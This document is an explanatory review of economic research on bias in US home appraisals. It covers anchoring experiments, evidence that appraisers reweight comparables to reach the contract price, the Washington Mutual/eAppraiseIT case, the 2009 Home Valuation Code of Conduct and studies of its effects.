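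The Volokh Conspiracy's *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013) distinguishes three ways an expert's testimony can favour the client. The expert may knowingly say what the client wants, may unconsciously try to be a good team member, or may hold unusual views that led the client to choose them. Murrie and colleagues ruled out the third by assigning each expert to a side. Real clients can choose their experts, so the bias in court could be larger than in the experiment. Similarly, a lender who keeps hiring appraisers who tend to value property generously would get high values without influencing anyone's judgement.

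The experiment does not show whether the bias was deliberate or unconscious. The experts' pay did not depend on their scores, but they might have hoped for more work from the side they thought had hired them.

### Varying the number and the client together

Broekema, Strohmaier and colleagues (2020), in *Are Business Valuators Biased?*, varied both influences in the same experiment. They asked practising business valuers for a quick second opinion on a struggling advertising agency that needed new capital. Half worked for the agency, which wanted a high value, and half for the investor, which wanted a low one. Within each half, some saw a report valuing the agency at €4.4 million and others one valuing it at €14.3 million. The valuers then gave the lowest and highest values they thought plausible.

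In the first experiment, with 179 valuers, the report came from the opposing side, so the valuers might have corrected for its author's bias instead of favouring their own client. Broekema and colleagues ran a second experiment with 138 other valuers, who read that an independent valuer had written the report. The table gives the average ranges in millions of euros.

| What the valuers saw or whom they worked for | First experiment | Second experiment |
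|---|---|---|
| Report at €4.4 million | 2.3 to 3.8 | 2.5 to 4.5 |
| Report at €14.3 million | 5.8 to 10.1 | 5.5 to 10.5 |
| Client was the investor | 2.9 to 5.5 | 3.2 to 6.6 |
| Client was the agency | 5.2 to 8.4 | 4.9 to 8.6 |

The report affected the valuations more than the client did. In the first experiment, the report accounted for 51% of the variation in the top of the range after allowing for the other factors, and the client accounted for 18%. In the second, the shares were 48% and 9%. But these figures overstate the effect of anchoring, because the two reports also contained different forecasts. The high report projected steep growth in sales and profits, which would justify a higher value if the valuers believed it.

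The client effect does not have this problem, since valuers on both sides saw the same reports. But they also heard that their client considered the valuation far too high or far too low, so the experiment does not separate the effect of working for a client from the effect of knowing the client's opinion. In the first experiment, valuers on both sides rated the agency's decline about equally severe, so they apparently agreed about the state of the business but still valued it differently.

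In the first experiment, 59% of participants believed that the opposing valuer's client had influenced that valuer's report, but only 25% believed that their own client had influenced them. Someone who does not notice a bias is unlikely to correct it after a warning, and may not respond to a reward for accuracy. Broekema and colleagues describe an experiment by Moore and others (2003) in which people playing auditors valued a company for its buyer or its seller. Paying them to be impartial did not reduce the gap between the two sides' valuations. In the appraisal model, such a payment should reduce deliberate bias because it raises *k*, the cost of distortion.

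These experiments show that either knowing a number or working for one side can be enough to change a valuation. They are less useful for comparing the size of the two effects in a mortgage appraisal. A participant who spends an hour on an unfamiliar property, with no licence at risk, may rely on a number more than a working appraiser would. The participant also has no regular client to lose, so the experiments probably understate the effect of incentives.

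Low anchors lowered estimates in the laboratory just as high anchors raised them, so anchoring alone cannot explain why so few US appraisals fall just below the contract price. Loyalty to the client may influence appraisers as well as the hope of future work, and a firewall would not necessarily remove that loyalty.

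## What appraisal records show

In the United States in 1993, appraisals for home purchases were rarely below the sale price. Cho and Megbolugbe (1996), in *An Empirical Analysis of Property Appraisal and Mortgage Redlining*, compared appraised values with sale prices for more than 600,000 loans that Fannie Mae bought that year. About 5% of the appraisals were below the price and 31% equalled it exactly. Another 25% were above the price by no more than 1%, while only 1.6% were below it by 1% or less.

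Theories at the time described an appraiser who combines the price with earlier sales nearby, weighting each by its reliability. Such an appraiser's valuations would often be close to the price but rarely equal to it, with some above and some below. Cho and Megbolugbe thought a more likely explanation was that everyone involved, including the appraiser, wants the sale to go through.

Low appraisals were more common when the buyer made a large down payment. They made up 8.3% of appraisals for loans below 75% of the home's value, but 3.2% for loans above 90%. Appraisers may feel freer to report a low value when the buyer can absorb it. But the data included only loans that Fannie Mae had bought, and a sale to such a buyer is more likely to go through despite a low appraisal, which could also explain the difference.

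### Sales that drop out of the data

Unbiased appraisers could produce figures close to those of 1993, because the records leave out sales that fell through and low appraisals often lead sellers to accept a lower price. Suppose that unbiased appraisers value 100 homes and put 50 of them below the contract price. At the rates that Hamilton Fout and Vincent Yao found after low appraisals, about 16 of those 50 sales fall through, and in about 26 the seller accepts a lower price. Assume that the new price equals the appraised value and that no sale fails for any other reason. Of the 84 sales that close, 8 (10%) have an appraisal below the final price, and 26 (31%) have an appraisal that matches it exactly.

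Kruger and Maturana (2018), in *Collateral Misreporting in the RMBS Market*, tested this objection on loans from before the 2008 crisis. In the internal records of New Century, a large subprime lender, 45% of purchase appraisals equalled the price and 98% were at or above it. Appraisals clustered similarly in applications that New Century never funded. Kruger and Maturana also simulated how the results would change if loans with low appraisals dropped out of the data, and found that this explained little of the gap between appraisals and automated valuations. Assuming that lenders rejected extreme numbers of loans explained more of the average gap, but still not how often appraisals exceeded the automated values.

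The unfunded applications are weaker evidence than they look. *Competition and Appraisal Inflation*, by Conklin, Coulson and colleagues, uses the same lender's records and points out that honest low appraisals often never reached the lender for final approval. A loan officer who knew that a low value would end the deal had little reason to submit the appraisal.

A better test needs the original contract prices and the failed applications. *The Influence of Contract Prices and Relationships on Collateral Valuation*, by Eriksen, Fout and colleagues, uses records of 6.5 million appraisals from 2013 to 2017 that include both, collected through software that many lenders use to process applications. Cancelled sales therefore stay in the sample, and a low appraisal does not count as an exact match if the price is later renegotiated down to it. Even so, only 7.9% of appraisals were below the contract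 price, and 29.4% equalled it. Fannie Mae's automated estimates for the same homes were below the contract price 46.3% of the time, a difference that missing sales cannot explain.

However, the appraised values were on average only 0.4% higher than the automated estimates. A high confirmation rate therefore does not mean that appraisers overstate the typical home's value by much. Many of the values they raise may need only a small increase to reach the price.

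### The same house appraised twice

An automated estimate is an imperfect benchmark because it cannot detect a new kitchen or a damp wall. Eriksen and colleagues instead compared appraisers with each other in their repeat-appraisal study. They found 8,533 homes that Fannie Mae had taken over after foreclosure and that two appraisers had valued within six months of each other between 2012 and 2015.

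Fannie Mae hired the first appraiser to help it market the home, before there was a buyer or a contract price. The second appraiser worked for the buyer's lender and had the contract. The two appraisals were 82 days apart on average, and nobody repaired or altered the homes in between. The researchers kept each pair of appraisals whether or not the sale closed.

The two appraisers often disagreed about the house itself. On six-point scales, they gave it the same rating for condition only 56% of the time and for construction quality only 60%. The second appraiser's ratings were better by an average of 0.3 points for condition and 0.1 for quality. Most of the disagreement went in both directions, so vague definitions probably caused more of it than bias did.

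The second appraisers chose fewer comparables than the first, 3.8 on average against 6.4. The average prices of the two sets were almost identical, at $166,528 and $165,842. But the average price of the second appraisers' comparables was within 10% of the contract price for 65% of homes, compared with 48% for the first appraisers' comparables.

The adjustments differed more. Foreclosed homes are often the cheapest in their neighbourhood, so an appraiser usually has to lower the comparables' prices. The first appraisers lowered them by about $7,400 on average, and the second by about $2,400. *Appraisal overvaluation* (Mayer and Nothaft, 2022) also found bias in the price adjustments in ordinary appraisals from 2015 and 2016, where the comparables were generally worth more than the home.

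When weighting their adjusted comparables, the second appraisers almost always chose weights that raised the value if the comparables' average was just below the contract price, but rarely did so if it was already at or above that price. The first appraisers' weights showed no sharp change at the contract price.

The table gives the share of homes for which each appraiser's figure was at or above the contract price at each stage.

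| Stage | First appraiser, no contract price | Second appraiser, with contract price |
|---|---|---|
| Average of comparables before adjustment | 67.7% | 80.7% |
| Average after adjustment | 54.1% | 82.2% |
| Final appraised value | 44.7% | 92.7% |

The first appraisers' share fell towards half as they refined their estimates, while the second appraisers' share rose. Exact matches with the contract price rose from 3.0% to 19.2%.

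The final values differed by about $6,400 on average. About $5,700 of that difference was already present after the adjustments, so the adjustments account for most of it. Weighting added little to the average difference, but it moved many appraisals from just below the contract price to exactly that price.

The second appraisals were 5.7% higher than the first. Adjusting for the rise in local house prices between the two dates reduces the gap to 4.2%. Adjusting also for differences in how the appraisers described the house reduces it to 3.1%, but this may remove some of the bias itself, since a flattering description is one way to justify a higher value.

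The journal version of the study, published in 2020, gives a range of 4.2% to 8.3%. The lower end matches the 2016 estimate after accounting for local price changes. No estimate in the 2016 version is above 5.7%, so the upper end must come from later changes to the analysis. Both versions support the 4.2% figure, which is $12,600 on a $300,000 house.

#### Could the price have taught the second appraiser something?

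The second appraiser knew what a real buyer had agreed to pay. The first appraiser lacked this market evidence, so some difference between the two values is legitimate. But learning the contract price gave the second appraiser no reason to go past it. The first appraisers' values were on average 1.0% below that price, so learning it should have raised the average by about 1%. Instead, the second appraisers' values were on average 4.0% above the contract price.

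If the foreclosed homes were bargains, the second appraisers were right to value them above the price. But the first appraisers should then have done the same, unless something made them cautious.

The first appraiser worked for the owner of an empty house, who might have welcomed a modest value that would help it sell quickly, while the second worked for a lender with a sale waiting to close. The 4.2% gap therefore measures the combined effect of changes in the appraiser's knowledge and incentives. It may also include some undervaluation by the first appraisers.

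Among other reforms, Eriksen and colleagues recommend withholding the contract price from appraisers. Their results suggest this would remove most exact matches, but not necessarily the whole 4.2%, because the incentive would remain.

The foreclosed homes were also unusually cheap, with an average contract price of about $156,000, half that of ordinary purchases. But 92.7% of their second appraisals were at or above the contract price, almost the same as the 92.4% among 3.75 million ordinary purchase appraisals from about the same period.

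### Choosing weights that reach the price

Suppose the contract price is $300,000 and the adjusted comparables are $282,000, $291,000 and $303,000. Equal weights give $292,000. But weights of 5%, 15% and 80% give

0.05 × $282,000 + 0.15 × $291,000 + 0.80 × $303,000 = $300,150

which the appraiser can round to $300,000. The appraisal now rests almost entirely on the most expensive comparable. If the contract price had been $295,000, milder weights of 20%, 30% and 50% would have been enough. If it had been $305,000, no set of weights could have reached it, and the appraiser would have had to change an adjustment or find another comparable.

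Eriksen and colleagues compared the values reported in the 6.5 million appraisals with the values that equal weights would have given. Equal weights would have put 74.8% of appraisals at or above the contract price. The actual share was 92.1%, a difference of about 17 percentage points, or more than 1.1 million homes. In the published version, they describe this as an additional 23%, which is the increase relative to 74.8%.

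Appraisers chose weights that brought the value up to the contract price or higher for 69% of homes whose equally weighted average was below that price. They chose weights that brought the value below the contract price for fewer than 0.5% of homes whose average was at or above it.

Appraisers can have good reasons to weight comparables unequally. A comparable may deserve more weight if it is next door rather than a mile away, or if it needs few adjustments. Appraisers also round to the nearest thousand dollars. To test these explanations, Eriksen and colleagues looked at how often appraisers reported more than the equally weighted average. Appraisers did so for 15.8% of homes when that average was at or above the contract price, and 73.8 percentage points more often when it was below. After allowing for distance, similarity, rounding, the season and each appraiser's own habits, the difference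 was still 72.6 points.

The effect weakened as the shortfall grew. Appraisers were 68 percentage points more likely to raise the value when a home's average was less than 1% below the price than when it was just above the price. When the average was 4% to 5% below, they were 53 points more likely to do so. This fits the idea that appraisers tolerate only limited distortion.

The contract price might also help an appraiser judge which comparable is the best match. If a buyer has agreed to pay $300,000, the comparable at $303,000 may resemble the house more than the one at $282,000. By the same reasoning, a contract price below the average should shift weight to the cheaper comparables. Appraisers do this to some extent. In the repeat-appraisal study, weighting reduced the second appraisers' average excess over the contract price from 5.9% to 4.0%.

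The sharp break at the price is harder to explain this way. An appraiser who treats the price as an imperfect clue should find a value $1,000 below it about as plausible as one $1,000 above it. But only the lower value might lead a lender to hold up the loan.

### Regular clients and competitors

In the weighting study, Eriksen and colleagues also measured how much an appraiser's regular clients matter. For each appraiser, they identified the lender, loan officer and real estate broker the appraiser worked with most often, then compared the appraiser's work for these three with the same appraiser's work for others.

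When the equally weighted average was below the contract price, appraisers were 2.0 percentage points more likely to reach that price for their most frequent lender. The increase was 1.9 points for their most frequent loan officer, 2.4 for their most frequent broker, and 3.5 when all three were involved. Regular loan officers made the most difference when the average was at least 5% below the contract price. In those cases, appraisers were 18% more likely to reach the price for their most frequent loan officer.

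Each appraiser serves as their own comparison, so the result does not simply reflect generous appraisers attracting more regular clients. It could partly reflect better information, since a broker who knows the appraiser may pass on useful comparable sales. The data also identified loan officers and brokers only for loans that closed and that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac bought, so failed sales are missing here too.

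The effects are small compared with how often appraisers raised a below-price average to the contract price or higher, which was 69% of the time. Most of this reweighting would happen even without a favourite client. That does not rule out incentives, because an appraiser may also want to turn a new client into a regular one.

Agarwal and colleagues found that appraisers who got at least 85% of their business from one lender delivered 25.5% more exact matches to that lender than other appraisers did, and 18.9% fewer to their other clients. The results for appraisers who were about to stop working are more mixed. They delivered more exact matches on average, but the number rose less with the amount of past business than it did for other appraisers, as one would expect if they cared less about future orders.

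Lenders also seem to dislike values that are far too high. One extra appraisal that came in more than 15% above the contract price reduced an appraiser's later business from that lender by 5.6%. An appraiser who wants to keep a client has some reason to lower very high values as well as to raise low ones, which could also explain why so many values fall just above the price.

Appraisers might also confirm the price because it takes less work than defending a different value. Agarwal and colleagues tested this by counting comparables, and found that appraisers used more of them when the appraisal exactly matched the price than when it was above the price. The number of comparables is a crude measure of effort, but the result does not suggest that appraisers match the price to save work.

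By contrast, Tzioumis (2017) found no connection between inflated appraisals and how much work an appraiser later received. Conklin and colleagues reply that the data contained very few appraisals below the price, so Tzioumis was in effect measuring how far values were above it. A loan officer has no reason to reward an appraiser for going $20,000 over the price instead of matching it. The test therefore missed the comparison that should matter most, between appraisals that reach the price and those that fall short.

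If appraisers inflate values to win orders, they should do so more when a loan officer can easily replace them. In Conklin and colleagues' model, orders are harder to win when more appraisers compete for each sale, which makes each appraiser more tolerant of inflated values.

They tested the prediction on New Century's loans from 2003 to 2006. Where competition was one standard deviation higher, the share of exact matches was 3.7 percentage points higher when they measured competition by the number of appraisers per transaction, and 1.6 points higher when they used a standard measure of market concentration. Competition had a stronger effect where house prices were rising quickly, but by 2006 the overall effect was no longer statistically significant.

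Housing booms may draw more people into appraisal and also make lenders more careless, so the comparison does not prove that competition causes the bias. If competition does cause it, a rule that stops loan officers from choosing appraisers would leave some of the bias, because appraisers would still compete for orders from whoever chooses them.

### Two descriptions of the same comparable

A misreported floor area is easier to check than the choice of an expensive comparable, which is a matter of judgement. An appraiser can raise a valuation by making a comparable sound worse than it is. If a comparable has 2,000 square feet and the appraiser reports 1,900, an adjustment of $100 per square foot wrongly adds $10,000 to its price.

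Eriksen, Kuang and Zhu (2024), in *Attribute misreporting and appraisal bias*, looked for misreporting in 4.6 million loan applications from 2013 to 2017. Their strongest test compared an appraiser's descriptions of the same past sale when the appraiser used it as a comparable for several houses. These descriptions should have matched even if the comparable was later renovated, because they concern the property as it was when it sold.

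Some appraisers described a comparable property as worse when the contract price of the house being appraised exceeded an automated estimate of its value, which is when they would most need a higher appraisal. Among appraisers who had described the same comparable more than once, 31% significantly understated at least one feature in more than 10% of their appraisals.

The average effect was small. In an earlier version of their paper, Eriksen and colleagues found that appraisers reported an average of 4 fewer square feet when the contract price was above the automated estimate. At $100 per square foot, that adds $400. But the average includes many consistent descriptions, so it can hide larger changes by a few appraisers.

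The paper interprets this pattern as evidence of deliberate inflation. That is more convincing for floor area than for condition or view, which an appraiser may honestly judge against the house they are valuing. If that house is better than the computer's estimate suggests, an ordinary comparable may look worse beside it. The comparable's floor area should be the same whichever house it is compared with, although an appraiser may consult different records at different times.

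### Refinancing, where there is no contract price

A refinancing has no contract price for the appraiser to confirm, but the owner may still need the appraisal to reach a certain value. Agarwal, Ben-David and Yao (2013), in *Collateral Valuation and Borrower Financial Constraints*, measured bias in refinancing appraisals by comparing each one with the price when the same house later sold. They used homes that had sold twice to estimate how much local prices had changed between the two dates. They analysed more than a million pairs of transactions from 1990 to 2011.

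Appraisals were 4.6% too high when owners refinanced only to change the interest rate or length of the loan, and 6.8% too high when they also took out cash. The bias was about 2 percentage points larger when a broker or other third party had arranged the loan. It was much smaller when the loan was close to the largest Fannie Mae would buy, where a higher appraisal could not increase the loan much.

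The method assumes that the later sale price is an unbiased measure of value. The method would overstate the bias if owners neglected their homes after refinancing or had to sell them cheaply. Agarwal and colleagues tested for changes in the homes and for differences between homes that sold and those that did not, and their results largely held.

Without a contract price, an appraiser can work out the target figure from the loan. If an owner wants to borrow $240,000 at 80% of the home's value, the target is $300,000. In New Century's records, Kruger and Maturana found that 45% of refinancing loans had a loan-to-value ratio at an exact multiple of five, such as 80% or 85%. Appraisals at these ratios were also higher relative to automated valuations. If owners chose the loan amount after seeing the appraisal, that could explain the round ratios but not the higher appraisals. Hiding the contract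 price would therefore not hide the target in a refinancing unless the loan amount were hidden too.

Suppose the $300,000 appraisal is 6.8% too high. The house is then worth about $281,000, and the $240,000 loan is about 85% of its value rather than 80%. Agarwal and colleagues found that borrowers with inflated appraisals defaulted more often, and that correcting the loan-to-value ratio for the estimated bias gave extra information about who would default.

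We cannot tell from this how many defaults accurate appraisals would have prevented, because owners who are short of money have the most reason to seek a high value and are also the most likely to miss payments. But lenders seem to have known that these loans were riskier. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that interest rates accounted for 60% to 90% of the bias. Investors in securities backed by such mortgages were less well protected. Kruger and Maturana found that pools with more inflated appraisals had larger losses but did not pay investors a higher yield.

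## Firewalls and intermediaries: US appraisals before and after 2009

In spring 2006, Washington Mutual, the largest savings and loan institution in the United States, hired two AMCs to arrange its appraisals. One was eAppraiseIT, a subsidiary of First American Corporation, and the other was eAppraiseIT's main competitor. The bank therefore had intermediaries between its loan officers and appraisers three years before the HVCC made that arrangement common.

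Judge Charles Ramos (2009), in *People v First Am. Corp*, summarised the New York Attorney General's account of what happened next. Washington Mutual's loan staff soon complained that eAppraiseIT's values were too low for loans to close. The contract allowed the bank to request a "reconsideration of value" when it disagreed with an appraisal. Loan officers used this to name the exact value they needed, or to challenge the same appraisal several times. An eAppraiseIT executive described this as "direct pressure on the appraiser for a higher value without any additional information".

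The bank used two AMCs, so it could compare them. In December 2006, another eAppraiseIT executive told colleagues that the bank was unhappy because eAppraiseIT's values were lower than its competitor's. The bank had already indicated that it might give eAppraiseIT more business once "the appraisal issues" were resolved. In February 2007, it demanded that eAppraiseIT use only "proven appraisers" chosen by the bank's loan staff. Whether appraisers stayed on this list would depend on how often they reached the value the loan needed. eAppraiseIT's president told First American that "we have agreed to roll over and just do it".

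The New York Attorney General sued First American and eAppraiseIT in November 2007, but not Washington Mutual. By then eAppraiseIT had supplied the bank with about 262,000 appraisals, according to the Attorney General's *NY Attorney General Sues First American And Its Subsidiary* (2007). First American replied that the suit had "no foundation in fact or law" and took a handful of emails out of context (Inman, 2007).

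The case went to trial in June 2012 and ended in a $7.8 million settlement later that year. In *A.G. Schneiderman Secures $7.8 Million Settlement With First American Corporation And Eappraiseit*, the Attorney General's office recounts testimony from appraisers who stopped receiving work after years of satisfactory service. They learned they had been dropped from the list for refusing to provide the values loan officers wanted. An expert witness testified that the appraisals were generally higher than independent benchmarks.

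The intermediary did not remove the appraisers' incentive to please the bank. The bank could use a single list to stop an appraiser from getting work from any of its loan officers.

### What the code barred

The Attorney General, Andrew Cuomo, then turned to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which bought the bank's loans. Calculated Risk's *NY AG Subpoenas Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac* (2007) records that he demanded information about those loans and how the two companies checked appraisals. He also threatened to sue them, according to HousingWire's *Revised Appraisal Code Generates Conflict*. In March 2008 they agreed to adopt the HVCC. After public comments and revisions, it took effect on 1 May 2009, as their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, had announced (FHFA 2008).

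Lenders had to follow the code to sell loans to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, although it was neither a law nor a regulation and the main federal bank regulators opposed it. Ding and Nakamura report that the two companies accounted for about 69% of US mortgages in 2009. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures mortgages against default, adopted the code in January 2010. Together, the three accounted for about 90% of the market.

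The table summarises the main rules in FHFA's *Home Valuation Code of Conduct* (2008).

| Subject | What the code barred | What it still allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the appraiser | Selection by loan production staff, mortgage brokers or real estate agents | Selection by other lender staff or an AMC |
| Paying the appraiser | Fees that depend on the reported value | Payment by the lender or its AMC |
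| Discussing the value | Substantive discussions between loan staff and the appraiser | Requests to explain the value or correct factual errors |
| Supplying a target figure | A desired value or loan amount | A copy of the sales contract |
| Ordering a second appraisal | Ordering another appraisal without good reason | A new appraisal if the first appeared flawed, or under an existing quality-control policy |
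| Dropping an appraiser from a list | Removal without prompt written notice and evidence of a good reason | Routine list management under a written policy |
| Using the lender's own appraisers | Appraisers answerable to sales or loan staff | Employees or an affiliated AMC, if the lender kept them separate from those staff |

The code blocked the methods that Washington Mutual had allegedly used. Loan officers could no longer choose a panel of appraisers or keep challenging a value simply because it was too low. The code also prohibited withholding future business to influence a value, but a lender could still send an appraiser fewer orders without giving notice.

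The code still let appraisers read the contract price in a purchase. Refinancing has no sales contract, so this exception did not apply, and the lender could not disclose the requested loan amount either. The code was almost entirely a firewall for purchases, but for refinancing it added partial blinding. The blinding was partial because a homeowner could still tell the appraiser what value the loan required.

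### From the code to today's rules

In July 2010, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, its main financial reform after the crisis. The Act ended the HVCC but wrote several of its provisions into law. *Are Appraisal Management Companies Value-Adding?* (Shui and Murthy, 2018) explains that the Act also responded to complaints about AMCs. AMCs had to register with the states where they operated and use only licensed or certified appraisers, and appraisers' fees had to be "customary and reasonable".

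Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac replaced the code with their own Appraiser Independence Requirements in October 2010. In the current version, Fannie Mae bars loan officers from selecting appraisers, even from an approved list, and bars anyone from creating a separate list for a particular loan officer. The requirements no longer include the code's rule about notifying appraisers in writing when a lender drops them from a list.

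The exception for the sales contract remains, but the lender may provide the contract only after engaging the appraiser. This prevents a lender from showing the price to several appraisers and hiring the one who seems most willing to confirm it.

### Low appraisals after the firewall

Ding and Nakamura tested the code's effect on purchase appraisals by comparing the change among homes subject to the code with the change among homes that were not, a method called difference-in-differences. They used appraisals from loan applications, including rejected ones, and compared each appraised value with the original contract price.

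Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac cannot buy loans above a legal size limit, known as jumbo loans, so the code did not cover them. The appraisal data contained prices rounded to the nearest band but no loan amounts. Ding and Nakamura therefore assumed that buyers typically borrow 80% of the price, and used homes priced above 1.25 times the loan limit as the comparison group. Where the limit was $417,000, that threshold was about $521,000. The covered group was homes priced between half the threshold and the threshold.

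The researchers compared October 2008 to March 2009 with June to November 2009, leaving out April and May because lenders were adjusting to the new rules. The table shows the shares before any statistical adjustment.

| Appraised value | Covered group, before | Covered group, after | Comparison group, before | Comparison group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the contract price | 11.0% | 15.2% | 11.4% | 14.2% |
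| Equal to it | 34.7% | 36.1% | 38.0% | 39.9% |
| Above it by up to 5% | 40.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% | 34.0% |
| Above it by more than 5% | 13.6% | 9.3% | 15.7% | 11.9% |

The share of low appraisals rose by 4.2 percentage points in the covered group and 2.7 points in the comparison group, a difference of about 1.5 points. After adjusting for the lender, the metropolitan area and neighbourhood conditions, including recent price changes and foreclosures, Ding and Nakamura estimated that the code raised that share by 2.1 points. The share of appraisals at least 5% above the contract price fell by 1.2 points, though the evidence for that change was weaker.

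Exact matches with the contract price increased in both groups, but by about half a point less in the covered group. The firewall therefore appears to have had little effect on how often appraisers reported exactly the contract price, although Calem and colleagues found a reduction in the same database over a longer period.

#### How much of the change came from the code?

Only about 23% of buyers who took out a mortgage on a home above the price cutoff used a jumbo loan. Most of the others made larger down payments to keep their loans below the limit, so the code could still apply to them even though they were in the comparison group.

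The code probably did not affect covered loans equally in both groups. If it had, the 2.1-point difference would imply a true effect of about 9 points, because only 23% of the comparison group was not covered, but low appraisals rose by only 4.2 points in the covered group. Ding and Nakamura more plausibly suggest that appraisers had less reason to inflate values for buyers who made large down payments, so the code would have had less bias to remove among those buyers. Having covered loans in the comparison group should still make the estimated effect too small, so Ding and Nakamura regard 2.1 points as a lower bound.

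That holds only if nothing else affected the two groups differently in 2009. House prices had just reached their lowest point, serious mortgage delinquencies were still rising, and cheaper homes had lost more of their value than expensive ones. Ding and Nakamura left out the cheapest homes and adjusted for price changes in each part of the market, but these steps may not have accounted for every difference.

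The estimated effect varied by region, which is a reason for caution. It was 4.7 points in Arizona, California, Florida and Nevada, where the crash was most severe, but only about 0.9 points elsewhere. A firewall may have had more bias to correct in those four states. But the same pattern could appear if the crash had made cheaper homes there harder to value.

When Ding and Nakamura raised the price cutoff for the comparison group, the estimated effect grew to 2.7 points and then 3.3 points. They expected this, because more buyers of very expensive homes use jumbo loans. But a higher cutoff also makes the two groups less alike, so other differences between cheaper and more expensive homes could explain part of the increase.

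The timing suggests the code had some effect, which may have faded. The estimate was 3.0 points over three months and 1.9 points over a year. It was 3.6 points when measured against the months before the March 2008 announcement, perhaps because some lenders changed their practices before the code took effect. FHFA's *Strengthening Appraiser Independence and Improving the Valuation Process* (2009) notes that lenders had a four-month transition period.

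### Did the code prevent sales?

Ding and Nakamura also tested whether the code led lenders to refuse more loans because the house was inadequate collateral. They had exact loan amounts for this test, so they could compare loans below the size limit directly with jumbo loans. The code appeared to increase these refusals by 1.2 percentage points and refusals for any reason by 3.3 points.

Collateral refusals fell in both groups, from 3.2% to 2.7% in the covered group and by almost 1.5 points from 5.6% in the comparison group. The estimate therefore depends on assuming that the covered group's rate would have fallen as much as the comparison group's without the code. But lenders may have been recovering from a period of unusual caution about jumbo loans, whose overall refusal rate fell from 24% to 17%.

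The increase in low appraisals also seems too small to explain 1.2 points. Fout and Yao's *Housing Market Effects of Appraising Below Contract* (Fannie Mae, 2016) estimates that a low appraisal raises the risk of a delayed or cancelled sale by 7 percentage points. At that rate, 2.1 extra low appraisals per 100 would disrupt only about 0.15 extra sales, and even 9 would disrupt only about 0.6.

That estimate comes from 2011 and 2012, and buyers in 2009 may have found it harder to cover a shortfall. But the comparison suggests that the estimated increase in refusals includes something besides the code's effect on appraisals. That increase also shrank to 0.5 points when Ding and Nakamura used a full year before and after the change.

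Ding and Nakamura concluded that the code made it harder to buy homes during the crash and may have worsened the fall in prices. Whether a lost sale did harm depends partly on whether the low appraisal was accurate. Ding and Nakamura could measure how far appraisals were from the contract price, but they could not tell which appraisals were accurate.

### Refinancing and defaults

*Can regulation de-bias appraisers?* (Agarwal, Ambrose and Yao, 2020) compared refinancing appraisals at large and small lenders. The code gave smaller lenders more room to use alternative safeguards and could exempt small banks from some rules if compliance would cause hardship. Inflated valuations at large lenders fell by 16% relative to small lenders and a placebo sample. Most of the inflation therefore remained, even though the code had also restricted what lenders could tell appraisers about the loan.

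The reduction for refinancing was clearest in markets with few sales and little financial distress. The effect Ding and Nakamura found on purchases, by contrast, was strongest in the states the crash had hit hardest. If the crash alone explained the change in appraisals, a refinancing effect mainly in less distressed markets would be surprising. This makes it more likely that the firewall reduced bias, though the two studies measured different things.

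*Appraisal inflation* (Shi and Zhang, 2015) compares refinancing loans bought by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac with other refinancing loans. It estimates the bias in a 2009 appraisal by comparing the appraisal with the price the owner originally paid for the house, adjusted for changes in local prices. Bias fell more for the loans Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought. Renovations could make an accurate appraisal look inflated by this method, but that would distort the comparison only if renovations changed differently in the two groups.

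The findings on defaults conflict. Shi and Zhang found lower default rates after May 2009 on loans subject to the code than on other loans. Agarwal, Ambrose and Yao found that the code increased defaults and made borrowers less likely to repay their loans early.

The results could differ because one study compared large lenders with small ones, while the other compared loans by who bought them. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac may also have tightened other lending standards in 2009, which would reduce defaults even if appraisals had not changed. But if lower appraisals kept some owners from refinancing again, those owners would have held their existing loans longer and had more time to default. More accurate appraisals should help lenders judge risk, but these studies do not establish that the code reduced losses.

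### The confirmation rate since 2007

Palim and Rosenblatt report that the confirmation rate among appraisals submitted to Fannie Mae fell from 98% in 2007 to 94% in 2009, so the share of low appraisals tripled from 2% to 6%. The confirmation rate then gradually rose again, which could mean that lenders and appraisers had adapted to the firewall or that the market had recovered.

The confirmation rate depends heavily on which appraisals the data include. In Ding and Nakamura's records, which include refused applications, low appraisals rose from 4–6% in 2006 and 2007 to 15.2% in the third quarter of 2009. The confirmation rate in that quarter was therefore about 85%, well below the Fannie Mae figure for the same year.

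Low appraisals later became common again without a new firewall. They rose from 8.4% of purchase appraisals in 2013 to 15.2% in 2021, according to FHFA's *Uniform Appraisal Dataset Aggregate Statistics*. The lending software company CoreLogic put the share at 11.3% in 2016, as reported in Inside Mortgage Finance's *Low Appraisals Result in More Than 10 Percent Of Purchase-Mortgage Applications* (2016). The share was 12% in 2022, implying a confirmation rate of 88%, and returned to more typical levels in early 2023, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Appraisal Time Adjustments Are Underused*.

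The article attributes much of the increase in 2021 and 2022 to rapidly rising house prices. Appraisers rely on comparables that sold months earlier, and their estimates will be too low if they do not adjust those prices enough for the rise since then. The confirmation rate can therefore fall because of outdated prices, even if appraisers have not become more independent.

The same delay cannot easily explain the increase in low appraisals in 2009. Prices had been falling, so older sales should have made appraisals too high, and fewer should have come in low. But foreclosures were also common, and appraisers who used these cheap sales as comparables could have arrived at lower values. The confirmation rate alone cannot separate these effects from the effect of the code.

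Much of the strongest evidence of bias also dates from after the firewall was introduced, including Eriksen and colleagues' study of repeat appraisals from 2012 to 2015. This is consistent with the threshold model, in which reducing the penalty for low appraisals may not change many reports.

### Did AMCs make appraisals more independent?

AMCs had existed since the late 1960s, but they grew quickly after 2009. In Ding and Nakamura's data, their share of appraisals rose from 4.5% in the second quarter of 2009 to 47.6% at the end of 2011. Industry participants told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, that AMCs handled 60% to 80% of appraisals by 2011. Citing the same interviews, Shui and Murthy write that some lenders wrongly believed the HVCC required them to use an AMC.

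A lender could instead assign the job to employees outside its sales department. American Banker's *Seldom Heard Appraisals of Home Valuation Code* describes lenders that did this. An executive at one of them reported that appraisals had become better and faster while appraisers' fees stayed the same. His account is anecdotal, but it shows that a lender could build a firewall without paying an intermediary.

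Early data suggested that appraisal management companies (AMCs) made appraisers more independent. Shui and Murthy quote results from Calem and colleagues showing that in 2009, an AMC appraisal was about 80% as likely to equal the contract price as one ordered directly by a lender. The difference narrowed in later years. Ding and Nakamura also found that low appraisals were 2.5 to 7.4 percentage points more common when lenders used AMCs than when they ordered directly.

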